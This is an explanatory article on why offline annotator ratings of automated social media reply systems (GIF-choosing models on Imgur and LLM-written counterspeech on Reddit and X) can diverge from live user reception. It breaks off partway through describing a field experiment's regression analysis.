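# Gaps between annotator ratings and live user reception of generated social media replies

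## What do raters measure, and what do live users measure?

Software can answer a social media post by writing a reply or by choosing one from a stock of existing messages or images. Some systems are meant to amuse, some to give advice, and some to make the author of a hateful post reconsider. Researchers commonly compare these systems by their offline ratings or their live reception. For offline ratings, people outside the conversation, called raters or annotators, judge samples of the output before any of it is posted. For live reception, researchers post the replies and record whether the platform's users vote, answer, click, delete something, or behave differently afterwards.

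A system that raters rank above others can still do worse with live users. Wang and Jurgens (2021), in *An animated picture says at least a thousand words*, tried five systems for choosing animated GIF replies on a live site, and the one that raters had placed second received the fewest upvotes. Researchers often use only ratings, on the working assumption that the better-rated system will also do better with users.

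### How an offline rating study works

Researchers collect a set of posts, have each system write a reply to each post, and give the replies to raters. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), which covers natural-language generation, lists experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and end users as possible raters. For dialogue, it recommends end users who hold the conversation themselves. Raters of social media replies usually read somebody else's exchange.

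*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) is a typical study of this kind. It used 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit. Crowdworkers saw each request with two unlabeled answers, the top-scoring human one and a machine's. They chose the more helpful answer, then graded the other as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. Three workers judged each case, and the majority decided. The best model beat the human answer 14.5% of the time.

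What raters are asked matters as much as who they are. "Is this reply appropriate?", "Is it persuasive?" and "Which of these is better?" can lead raters to choose different replies, since a polite reply may be appropriate without changing anyone's mind. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 text-generation papers and found that the criteria most characteristic of human evaluation in dialogue research were engagingness and appropriateness, neither of which is a prediction of votes. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that the framing of the question and the choice of scale can also change the result.

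Some studies try to close the gap between raters and users through the instructions they give raters. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) asked outside annotators to assess each dialogue as if they were the person in it. How well people can do this probably depends on who they are. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported for their own posts with those raters saw in them. Raters who were demographically similar to the writer identified more of the reported emotions, though the difference between individual raters was small (a median of 60% against 56%).

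Raters' preferences can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chat assistants, participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where the original preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a narrow win in an offline study may not hold when the same raters judge again, let alone on a live platform.

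The rater is increasingly a language model, known as an LLM judge. Yang and colleagues found that the share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Rankings are unreliable when raters disagree, so studies usually report how much their raters agree. Raw percentage agreement is misleading because two people who say "no" to nearly everything will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

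His smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 answers fall into the same category, two answers drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Meg and Owen differ only slightly less often, 40% of the time, so alpha is 0.095. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

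Alpha may be low because the raters were careless, the question was vague, or tastes differ, as one would expect with jokes. Even when alpha is high because two raters agree completely, they may judge a reply differently from the community that will see it.

### From answers to a ranking

The simplest way to rank systems is to average their scores. The scores most often come from a Likert scale, a row of fixed points such as 1 to 5; *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports a count in which 82 of 147 studies used one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved that such averages can reverse a rater's true preference. Suppose a rater values replies on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but rounds up to a whole number on the form. System X always produces replies worth 2.9, which the rater marks as 3. System Y alternates between replies worth 2.1 and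 3.1, which the rater marks as 3 and 4. The rater values X's replies more on average (2.9 to 2.6), but Y gets the higher average rating (3.5 to 3).

If the steps on the scale are equal, this can happen only when the two systems are within a point of each other, but new systems are often small improvements on old ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested for the problem using stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Average scores matched two of the five results they expected from earlier work. When raters instead read samples from two systems and said how likely they were to prefer one to the other, their answers matched all five. However, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a comparison in which continuous and discrete scales gave similar results, so the rounding problem may not be large in every study.

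Raters can instead compare replies in pairs, which gives each system a count of wins, losses and ties. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then assigns each system a strength, chosen so that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Pairwise counts don't record how much better the winning reply was. A system could win 60 of 100 comparisons but post something vile in one of the others. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, people may then reasonably prefer its rival.

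Systems that choose replies need a different kind of score, because they rank a whole library of candidates and post only the one at the top. Researchers often use normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, a measure from work on search engines. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, set out the idea: add up the grades of the items in a list, count each for less the lower it stands, and compare the total with that of an ideal list. In its common form,

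$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

where $rel_i$ is the raters' grade for the candidate in place $i$, $k$ is the length of the list, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. The divisors for the first three places are 1, 1.585 and 2.

Suppose two raters each answer yes or no to "is this reply appropriate?", and a candidate's grade is the number of yes answers. A system's top three candidates get grades of 2, 0 and 1, in that order, so its DCG is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The best ordering of the same candidates is 2, 1, 0, which gives a DCG of 2 + 0.63 + 0 = 2.63. The system's nDCG is therefore 2.5 / 2.63 = 0.95.

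Now suppose another system's three candidates all receive 1 because the raters split on every one. No reordering could improve this list, so its DCG equals its ideal, 2.13, and its nDCG is 1.0. This mediocre system scores higher than the one whose first choice both raters approved, because each ideal came from the system's own list. If the researchers pool the candidates of both systems, the best three grades available are 2, 1 and 1, and the ideal rises to 3.13. The system with the good first choice then scores 0.80 and the mediocre one 0.68. A reader therefore needs to know which pool supplied the ideal. Even with a sensible pool, nDCG describes a whole list, but the live user sees only the first item.

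Averaging nDCG over many posts can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, give a two-case example in which one recommender scores higher than another on average DCG (1.25 to 1.00) but lower on average nDCG. They also compared both measures with a week of live data from more than 40 million users of a short-video platform. In the main feed, daily values of their best version of DCG had a correlation of 0.98 with explicit signals such as likes, while nDCG had a correlation of −0.91. A week provides very few data points, and the grades came from logged behaviour, not from raters. When they compared an improved system with the old one, nDCG did correctly favour the improved system.

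### What live users do

On sites such as Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur, the most visible measure is the upvote score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. A reply with 12 upvotes and 3 downvotes scores 9, and so does a reply with 109 upvotes and 100 downvotes, even though 80% of voters upvoted the first and voters split almost evenly on the second. The score doesn't count people who scroll past without voting, and it also reflects things other than quality, such as how high in the thread the reply appeared.

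Votes come mostly from bystanders and may not match a careful outside reader's judgment. Zellers and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the top-scoring human-written Reddit answer with the human-written runner-up, and the crowdworkers preferred the runner-up 41% of the time. This is a hard test because the two answers may have had similar vote counts.

Other measures capture other reactions. The number of replies shows how much conversation a comment started, but it counts "thanks, that helped" and "what is this supposed to mean?" equally. A click shows curiosity about what a link leads to, but is weak evidence of satisfaction with it. The most demanding measure is later behaviour, such as whether someone who posted abuse deletes the post or posts less abuse over the following month. This is the outcome that matters for a reply meant to change somebody's conduct, and a high score from onlookers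 cannot replace it.

Reaction counts alone do not allow a fair comparison of two systems. If system A replies in the morning and system B in the evening, or if A happens to get the cheerful threads, the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the replies. A field experiment addresses this by randomly assigning posts or users to each system in the ordinary setting. Companies call their own versions A/B tests. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that random assignment balances everything else that could affect the outcome, so only the change under test and random noise can explain a difference. *Field Experiments on Social Media* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2022) adds that in academic field experiments, researchers administer the treatment without revealing that there is an experiment, so people react as they normally would.

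### Why so many studies rely on ratings

Ratings are cheap and quick. Zellers and colleagues paid $1.86 for each machine answer they tested, or roughly $400 per model. According to Jeunen and colleagues, a live test requires engineers to bring a new system up to production standard, takes days or weeks to yield a significant result, and may give users a worse experience in the meantime. They add that academic researchers rarely have access to a platform with real users.

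Safety is another reason not to test on live users. Zellers and colleagues wrote that the ideal test of machine advice would be to post it on Reddit and see whether it gained upvotes. They decided against this because the people asking had real problems and might act on bad advice, believing a human had endorsed it.

The need for consent alone pushes many researchers towards ratings, because paid raters have agreed to take part, unlike Reddit users in a covert field experiment. In *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American social media users and found that participants' awareness of the study was the factor they most often called extremely important (38%). The same people found four published field experiments broadly acceptable, so they did not object to live research as such.

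### Three kinds of gap

"Raters and users disagreed" can describe quite different findings, and each needs its own evidence.

A rank reversal occurs when one system scores higher in offline ratings but the other gets a better reception from live users. For example, raters might give system A an average of 4.1 and system B 3.6, while B's replies collect more upvotes than A's. To establish a reversal, researchers must put the same two systems through both tests, and both differences must be larger than chance would produce in samples of that size.

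A system's lead among raters can also shrink or vanish among live users. For example, raters might prefer A in 70% of comparisons while live users respond to A and B about equally. Ratings and votes come in different units, so the two leads can be compared only after converting both to a common measure, such as the share of contests won. A vanished lead is also easy to confuse with one that the experiment was too small to detect. In practice, a vanished lead matters less than a reversal, because a developer who trusted the raters has wasted some effort but has not picked the worse system.

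The last possibility is that raters call a reply persuasive, but the people who receive it post more abuse than if nobody had answered. Straub and colleagues cite research in which public fact-checking replies increased the sharing of misinformation and toxicity. Only a comparison with no reply can reveal this harm, because two systems could rank in the same order with raters and with users even if both made matters worse than not replying.

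## What happened when the second-rated reply model went live?

The best-documented candidate for a rank reversal is the GIF trial that Wang and Jurgens ran in 2021. They built three models that reply to messages with animated GIFs, added two crude baselines, and rated the choices of all five. All five then replied to real Imgur users for about five months. The model with the best ratings also won the most upvotes, but the second-rated model finished last, behind even a GIF picked at random.

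All five systems reply by choosing a GIF from the same fixed library of 115,586. A reply can be badly chosen, but it can't be garbled or ungrammatical as generated text can, which limits what we can learn from the trial about systems that write. The shared library also makes the comparison more controlled, because the systems differ only in how they choose from it.

### Five ways to choose a GIF

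Wang and Jurgens collected 1.56 million exchanges from Twitter in which someone had replied to a text message with a GIF. They used these exchanges for both the training examples and the GIF library, so even a GIF picked at random from the library was one that a person had once chosen as a reply.

The most elaborate system is PEPE, short for Pepe the King Prawn. A language model already trained on tweets turns the incoming message into a list of numbers. Another part of the system does the same for each GIF, using the caption printed on it, the objects visible in it and the names of those objects. Training moves the two lists closer together whenever a real person used that GIF to answer that message. To reply, PEPE compares the message with every GIF in the library and posts the closest match.

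The CLIP variant works in the same way but represents the GIFs more simply. Its design is borrowed from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, and it uses only the images, without the separate caption transcript that PEPE receives. The tag-based system looks for a GIF whose labels, such as "happy" or "exciting", suit the message. People had attached these labels to about a third of the GIFs.

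The two baselines choose GIFs without using the message. According to Wang and Jurgens's conference poster, the random system picks each GIF with equal probability, while distribution sampling picks each GIF in proportion to how often people use it.

### How the authors rated the choices

Wang and Jurgens did the rating themselves. They chose tweets of at least ten tokens (words or pieces of words) with no links and no mentions of other users. For each tweet, they judged whether each system's ten highest-ranked GIFs were appropriate replies. They rated 2,500 pairs of message and GIF, which works out to about 50 messages with ten GIFs from each of five systems.

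The two raters often disagreed, even though they had designed the task together and presumably shared some idea of what a good GIF reply looks like. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.462, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

They then scored each system's list of ten with nDCG. PEPE scored highest at 0.8145, followed by the CLIP variant at 0.5934, distribution sampling at 0.4969, the tag-based system at 0.4526 and the random baseline at 0.3273.

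The scores are given to four decimal places, but with so few messages, some of the gaps between them could be due to chance. If nDCG had a standard deviation of 0.3 across messages, the average over 50 messages would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.06. The CLIP variant's lead of 0.10 over distribution sampling would then fall below the usual threshold for statistical significance, while its lead of 0.27 over the random baseline would be well above it.

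### The trial on Imgur

From April to August 2021, the five systems posted 8,369 replies on Imgur, where a comment can be a GIF. They replied to the top comments on viral posts, and Wang and Jurgens recorded how users voted on each reply.

Replying to strangers who haven't agreed to take part carries some risk, since a system might post a cheerful GIF under a comment about a death, or answer an insult. A university ethics board approved the study. The systems replied to top comments on viral posts, so Imgur's users had in effect already vetted both the post and the comment. A keyword filter kept the systems away from sensitive subjects such as race and trauma. The GIFs came from GIPHY, which moderates its content, and the researchers watched the replies as they went out. These precautions also limit the result to popular threads that most people were enjoying, and it may not carry over to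 an argument or an obscure post.

The trial used Thompson sampling, which compares several systems while sending more and more of the traffic to the better ones. The method keeps a running estimate of each system's average reward and the uncertainty in that estimate. Before each reply, it draws one plausible value for every system's average reward and uses the system with the highest draw. Once the votes come in, it updates its estimate for that system.

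Suppose that after a few replies, system A seems to earn 12 points on average and system B 9, each with an uncertainty of 5 points. The two ranges overlap a lot, so B still produces the higher draw about a third of the time. If the averages stay the same after more replies but the uncertainty falls to 1 point, B produces the higher draw less than 2% of the time. This helps protect users, because fewer of them get replies from the worse system.

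However, Thompson sampling makes the results harder to interpret. A system that does well gets a growing share of the later replies, so if scores on Imgur drifted over the summer, the drift would affect the systems unequally unless the analysis adjusted for date. The method also tends to make weak systems look weaker than they are, because a system with an unlucky start gets fewer trials in which its average can recover, while one with a lucky start gets enough for its average to fall back to its true level. This bias is usually small once every system has many replies, but it would tend to exaggerate the result that matters here, the CLIP variant's low score.

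### How the regression compares the systems

A simple average of upvote scores would be at the mercy of a few outliers, because most replies get a handful of votes and a few get a great many. Wang and Jurgens used negative binomial regression, which suits counts of this kind. It models the expected score $\mu$ of a reply as

$$\log \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{system}} + \text{controls}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \mu + \kappa\mu^2$$

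The simpler Poisson model for counts assumes that the variance equals the mean. The extra term $\kappa\mu^2$ allows for the much wider spread seen in votes. The controls include the topic of the comment that the GIF answered, so that a system doesn't get credit for replying in popular conversations.

Each coefficient measures a system's difference from the random baseline on a logarithmic scale, so the baseline's own coefficient is zero. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the ratio of that system's expected score to the baseline's. PEPE's coefficient is 0.223, and $e^{0.223}$ is 1.25, so its expected score is about 25% higher than that of a random GIF in comparable circumstances. The CLIP variant's coefficient is -0.161, and $e^{-0.161}$ is 0.85, so its expected score is about 15% lower.

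| System | Rating (nDCG) | Place by rating | Live coefficient | Expected score compared with random | Place by live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPE | 0.8145 | 1 | 0.223 | 25% higher | 1 |
| CLIP variant | 0.5934 | 2 | −0.161 | 15% lower | 5 |
| Distribution sampling | 0.4969 | 3 | 0.057 | 6% higher | 2 |
| Tag-based | 0.4526 | 4 | −0.017 | 2% lower | 4 |
| Random | 0.3273 | 5 | 0 | (baseline) | 3 |

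If a random GIF earned 20 points in a conversation, the model would predict about 25 for PEPE's choice and 17 for the CLIP variant's.

This kind of regression can't handle negative numbers, so Wang and Jurgens counted every negative score as zero. A reply at −30 therefore counted the same as one that nobody voted on. This probably favors the systems with the riskiest replies. If random GIFs annoyed people more often than the CLIP variant's choices did, the zeroed scores understate that difference and make the random baseline look better than it should.

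### How strong is the reversal?

The two orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Five systems are too few to conclude much from this, because 41 of the 120 possible orders would match the rated order at least this well.

Ratings and votes agree on which system is better in six of the ten possible pairs. In one of the four disagreements, the raters put the tag-based system above the random baseline, while users put it below by only 2%. The other three all involve the CLIP variant, which beat distribution sampling, the random baseline and the tag-based system in the ratings but lost to all three in the votes.

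The strongest evidence for a rank reversal is the CLIP variant's loss to the random baseline. Its coefficient was −0.161 with a standard error of 0.058, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 24% below random. The gap between the two systems' annotator ratings was also large.

The evidence that the CLIP variant finished last is weaker than the evidence that it did worse than random. Wang and Jurgens ran significance tests of each system against the random baseline, but they report no test of the CLIP variant against the tag-based system, which finished just above it. Its last place therefore rests on point estimates, with a difference of 0.144 between the two coefficients. That difference might well be significant if both systems made about as many replies as the random baseline did, but Thompson sampling makes equal numbers unlikely.

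The systems in the middle of the live ranking are close to tied. If the standard errors for distribution sampling and the tag-based system resemble the CLIP variant's, neither is distinguishable from a random GIF. That would leave one clear winner, three systems at about the same level, and one below them. The raters did identify the winner, so a developer using their ratings would have chosen the best system but the wrong fallback.

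### Why would a fitting GIF do worse than a random one?

Most of the obvious explanations suggest only that a good rating should matter less on Imgur than it did in the study. They would bring the CLIP variant down towards the random baseline, but not below it. Because it fell below the baseline, either something made its choices less welcome than GIFs unrelated to the conversation, or the trial understated how well it did.

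One possible explanation is that the raters judged ten candidates for each message, while the users saw only one. If all ten are equally good, the first contributes only 22% of the DCG, and the other 78% comes from GIFs that users would never see. A system could therefore earn a respectable nDCG with a solid list and a poor first choice. *Memes-as-Replies* (Kohita and Yoshioka, 2026) shows a similar mismatch within a single set of ratings. It compared systems that answer a post with a panel from a manga comic. Of the text-matching systems with reported results, the one whose first choices raters found funniest had an nDCG over five candidates of 0.317, below the best score of 0.321. The differences are well within the margin of error, so this shows only that the two measures can rank systems differently. Wang and Jurgens could test the explanation by scoring only the top candidate in their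 existing ratings.

The normalisation method could also have raised the CLIP variant's rank. If Wang and Jurgens took each system's ideal from its own ten candidates instead of a shared pool, the CLIP variant could have scored well with only a few appropriate GIFs, and the three systems in the middle are close enough for that to affect their order. A different normalisation might move the CLIP variant down to third or fourth, but is much less likely to put it below random GIFs, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

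The setting also changed: the models were trained on Twitter data and the raters judged replies to tweets, but the votes came from Imgur, which has its own running jokes and its own idea of a good comment. Imgur comments are also usually about an image. "He knew exactly what he was doing" means little without the picture above it, and the GIF models use only the text of the message. The rated tweets did not have these difficulties because the filter had removed short messages and those that linked to something else, so in effect the raters tested the systems on the messages that were easiest to match.

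All of this should reduce the value of choosing a GIF to fit the text. That may well explain why the tag-based system lost its lead over the random baseline. But PEPE was trained on the same tweets and tested on the same comments, and it still won by 25%. The change of setting can explain the CLIP variant's result only if it hurt that model far more than PEPE, and even then it doesn't explain why users would prefer random GIFs.

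The choice of raters is a further concern, because there were only two and they had built three of the five systems. Researchers who recognise their own model's style may rate it generously without meaning to, which could have inflated the scores of PEPE, the CLIP variant and the tag-based system. It is also easy to guess that a GIF unrelated to the message came from a baseline. A panel of Imgur users might have ranked the systems differently. Still, the two raters didn't misjudge PEPE, and they scored the tag-based system below distribution sampling even though they had built it.

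### A bug in the early replies

A bug may instead explain the CLIP variant's result. Early in the trial, it made both PEPE and the CLIP variant post their tenth choice instead of their first. Wang and Jurgens concluded from their ratings of the candidates that this made little difference. That reasoning works only if ratings predict votes, and the CLIP variant's result is a reason to doubt that they do.

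The bug may also have had a lasting effect through Thompson sampling, which would have used both models less often afterwards if the tenth-choice GIFs scored poorly. PEPE evidently recovered, but the CLIP variant may not have. If it didn't, the faulty replies would make up a larger share of its total than of PEPE's, and its coefficient would partly reflect GIFs that it had ranked tenth. PEPE's success shows that the bug wasn't ruinous, but it could still explain a deficit of 15%. Repeating the regression without the early replies would show how much of the deficit remains.

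Wang and Jurgens did test one other explanation directly. Regular users might get bored if a system keeps reusing the same few GIFs, and stop upvoting them. The correlation between how often a GIF had appeared and the score it received was about −0.01, so a strong effect of repetition is unlikely. A weak effect is still possible, because the GIFs that appear most often may also be the ones people like best, and their appeal could offset the boredom.

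### Appropriate, or enjoyable?

The raters and the users also judged GIFs by different standards. Wang and Jurgens asked raters whether a GIF was an appropriate reply. Imgur users didn't have to consider that and upvoted GIFs they liked, including random ones with no particular connection to the comment. The second-place finish of distribution sampling is consistent with this. The method ignores the message but favours the GIFs that people use most, which are probably funny or charming in their own right.

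Enjoyment explains why an irrelevant GIF can do reasonably well, but it explains the CLIP variant's result only if an apt, dull reply does worse than a strange one. Kohita and Yoshioka provide some evidence that this can happen. They paired 250 invented social media posts with 400 panels from a Japanese manga and asked five crowdworkers whether each of the 100,000 combinations was funny. For a post about playing games until morning, the two best systems both chose a panel in which a character complains of having slept only two hours. The panel fits the post very well, but raters gave it a low score because it was so predictable.

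In Kohita and Yoshioka's results, a panel chosen at random struck 25.5% of raters as funny. Two CLIP-style systems, which matched the post to the picture, reached 28.0% and 28.2%, hardly better than chance. The best system that matched the post to the words spoken in the panel reached 32.0%, and GPT-5, simply asked to choose the funniest panel, reached 32.5%. Much of the humour apparently came from the words. If reaction GIFs work the same way, access to the captions may have let PEPE choose GIFs that were both apt and funny, while the CLIP variant chose GIFs that looked right but weren't funny.

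The parallel is limited because Kohita and Yoshioka used off-the-shelf matching models that hadn't learned from real replies, a language model wrote their posts, and no live audience voted on the results. Their picture-matching systems also performed slightly above the random baseline, not below it. They warn that reaction GIFs might give different results from manga.

Their raters hardly agreed with one another, either. Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha is 0 at chance level, was −0.022. Kohita and Yoshioka point out that all five raters agreed on 20.4% of the pairs, but when only about a quarter of all answers are "funny", five people answering independently would be unanimous about 23% of the time. The labels do contain some signal, since the better systems beat random selection by more than the margin of error, but a single pair's score is weak evidence of whether the joke works.

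The most convincing explanation for a result below the random baseline is that appropriate GIFs aren't always enjoyable, which gives users a reason to prefer an odd GIF to a suitable one. This isn't a full explanation, because PEPE's GIFs were by far the most appropriate and users liked them best, so appropriateness evidently didn't put people off in general. Users may delight in a very good match but find a near miss dull, though nobody has tested this on the GIFs that were actually posted. Researchers could test it by showing raters the Imgur comments with the GIFs posted under them and asking about both fit and enjoyment. Until then, the bug and the uneven sampling could also explain the result.

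### An offline test that came closer

Wang and Jurgens also ran an offline test that needed no raters. They took Twitter exchanges that the models hadn't been trained on and checked how highly each system ranked the exact GIF the person had used. This is a harsh standard because hundreds of other GIFs may have worked as well, and a random pick from the library has only a 1 in 115,586 chance of being right.

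Distribution sampling does not use the message, but it still matches the GIF a person used more often than that would suggest. If GIF $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all GIF replies, the chance of a match is $\sum_i p_i^2$. This sum is lowest when people use every GIF equally often and grows as a few GIFs come to dominate, so a system can get matches just by posting popular GIFs.

In this test, distribution sampling ranked above the CLIP variant, as it later did on Imgur. The test's ranking of all five systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with the live ranking, compared with 0.3 for the ratings. The difference is suggestive at best, since 14 of the 120 possible rankings would correlate with the live one at least this strongly. A plausible explanation is that people who post GIFs usually want to please an audience, so they choose based on what they expect others to enjoy as well as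 what fits, while the raters considered only fit.

Choosing the most popular item doesn't work everywhere. *A Generative Framework for Personalized Sticker Retrieval* (2025) describes a system for finding stickers, the small images people send in chats, on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. A baseline that returned the most popular stickers whatever the user had typed almost never found the right one. Its mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results, which would be 1 if a correct sticker always came first, was 0.007, compared with 0.207 for the new system. Someone who searches for "bye-bye" has said what they want, whereas Imgur's users hadn't asked for anything, so a popular GIF that ignored their comment could still be a pleasant surprise.

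### Votes and replies disagreed too

Besides upvotes, Wang and Jurgens modelled how many replies each GIF drew. PEPE drew fewer than the random baseline, with a coefficient of −0.450. If this is on the same logarithmic scale as the vote results, PEPE drew about 36% fewer replies.

This comparison holds the GIF's own upvote score constant, so it shows that a PEPE reply tends to start less conversation than a random reply with the same score. It doesn't show that PEPE drew fewer replies overall. PEPE's GIFs earned higher scores, which would make up some of the difference if high-scoring GIFs attract more attention and more replies. Holding the score constant also creates a statistical problem, because the score is affected by which system replied. A random GIF that reached 50 points may be unusually striking, and so may provoke more comment than a typical random GIF would.

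Even so, the two live measures point in different directions. This may be because a GIF that fits the comment perfectly completes the joke and leaves little to add, while an inexplicable one invites people to ask what it means. A developer who wanted approval would choose PEPE, but one who wanted conversation might hesitate. Live reception is thus not a single standard, and a finding that raters got the order wrong depends partly on which reaction the researchers chose to count.

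### Has anyone repeated the trial?

No one appears to have published a second live trial of these five systems, or another study that rates several image-reply systems and then releases them all to ordinary users. A new trial could use *gif reply*, Wang and Jurgens's public release of the project, which provides the code for all three models and an app that lets PEPE answer messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack would be a useful contrast to Imgur, since colleagues reply to people they know and have more reason to care whether a joke is appropriate.

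Later research has focused on better matching. *Emotion and Intention Guided Multi-Modal Learning for Sticker Response Selection* (2025) divides existing models for sticker replies into two groups. One matches the sticker's content to the conversation, and the other also considers either the emotion or the intention behind the message. The paper models emotion and intention together, aiming to choose stickers more accurately and make them more relevant. If Imgur's users are typical, greater relevance may not always make a reply more popular.

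In what the WeChat study calls an online test, twenty recruited people rather than ordinary users typed in 1,000 queries and clicked on the stickers they liked. The researchers merged the results of the new system and WeChat's existing one into a single list, without showing which system each sticker came from, and credited each click to the system that had supplied the sticker. The new system's click-through rate was 7.12% higher. When twenty recruited people compared whole pages of results, they also preferred the new system on balance.

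This agrees with the offline results, in which the new system beat every rival. However, WeChat's existing system wasn't among those rivals, and it ran without its usual personalisation. No pair of systems went through both tests, so the study couldn't have detected a rank reversal. People recruited to search for stickers and judge them are also more like raters than like Imgur's users, who came across the GIFs while doing something else and could scroll past without voting.

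## Does counterspeech that raters find persuasive work on the people it answers?

A GIF reply succeeds if the people who see it enjoy it. Counterspeech is a reply meant to make someone reconsider a hateful or toxic post they wrote. This is harder because that person, the main reader, didn't ask for the reply and probably won't like it.

Researchers have studied how persuasive outside raters find counterspeech and what its recipients do afterwards, but apparently never with the same replies. In one project, crowdworkers judged some contextualised replies (written for the particular post, user or community) more persuasive than generic ones. In a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, contextualised replies did no better than stock messages and on some measures did worse. The two studies define "generic" differently, so these results may not be a true rank reversal.

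### What raters thought of tailored replies

Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, used Meta's language model LLaMA2-13B to answer 128 toxic comments from five Reddit communities that discuss US politics. The baseline model received only the toxic comment. Other versions also received up to two earlier messages from the thread, ten of the user's past comments, or a summary of twenty of them. Some versions were trained further (fine-tuned) on counterspeech or on ordinary Reddit replies. The researchers tested 36 combinations, which produced 4,608 replies.

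That was too many for people to rate, so the researchers used automatic measures, such as readability and word overlap with the toxic comment, to pick six contextualised configurations. They added the baseline and took the 20 most typical replies from each of the seven.

One group of 2,444 crowdworkers saw only the toxic comments and the replies. Another 2,353 also saw context, including the previous message and a summary of the user. Each person rated 14 replies on five-point scales. Two questions concerned persuasion: whether the reply would bring the author back to the conversation civilly, and whether it would make the whole conversation more civil.

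Raters who did not see the context preferred the version given both the thread and the user's past comments, finding it more adequate than the baseline and more likely to persuade the author. Among raters who saw the context, the only version rated significantly more likely than the baseline to persuade the author was one given just the thread, and most other gains were not significant. Both groups scored all four fine-tuned configurations below the baseline on nearly every measure.

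The gains may be small. With 2,444 people rating both versions, even a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. The researchers plot each difference as a rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when raters favour neither version.

The raters also hardly agreed with one another. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), an extended report on the same experiment, gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.002 for the question about persuading the post's author, which is almost exactly chance. Thousands of ratings can still reveal a small average difference. But if one rater's opinion of a reply barely predicts another rater's, it is unlikely to predict the reaction of the post's author well.

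### Why raters preferred replies that sound like a moderator

The extended report also looks at why fine-tuning hurt. The researchers checked each reply for signs of moderation, such as a direct request to the user or an appeal to a rule of conduct. Every reply from the version that received the thread and the user's history had at least one such sign, while 90.6% of replies from a fine-tuned version with the same information had none.

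Replies from the unmodified and fine-tuned models sounded clearly different. When one user called the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic", the unmodified model's reply began, "Hi there! I understand that you may have strong feelings about religion", then asked for respect and kindness. A fine-tuned version answered a different comment with "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." Fine-tuned replies were also much shorter, averaging 17 tokens compared with 73 for the unmodified model.

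Raters scored replies without a moderator's framing as less adequate (Cliff's delta of −0.44). In a random pair of one framed and one unframed reply, the framed one is 44 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower. Raters preferred the framed replies even though they found them the most machine-like. So they were partly rewarding replies for sounding like counterspeech. An onlooker may reasonably value that, but the person receiving the reply may feel lectured.

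Choosing typical replies also kept all the toxic ones from the raters. Between 3% and 13% of the fine-tuned versions' full output was toxic by the researchers' measure, and a live system would have posted those replies unless somebody intervened.

### A field experiment on people who had posted hate

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested replies on the people they were meant to change. In June and July 2024 they searched X for slurs and other keywords, checked by hand that the posts were hateful, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. One group received no reply. Two received stock messages, one appealing to empathy for the people under attack and the other warning about the consequences of posting hate. For the other two, Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote an empathetic reply or a warning for the particular post. The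 researchers sent the replies from accounts that they ran by hand and had made to look like those of ordinary users.

The analysis covers 2,664 people. The researchers removed 99 others whose accounts X had suspended or who had changed their privacy settings, and 15 who opted out when told about the study. They followed each account for two weeks and recorded whether the person deleted the original post, how many hateful posts they published afterwards, and how the average toxicity of their posts changed. Software classified up to 100 of each person's later posts.

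| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per person | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are raw averages. To allow for differences between users, Bär and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each comparison:

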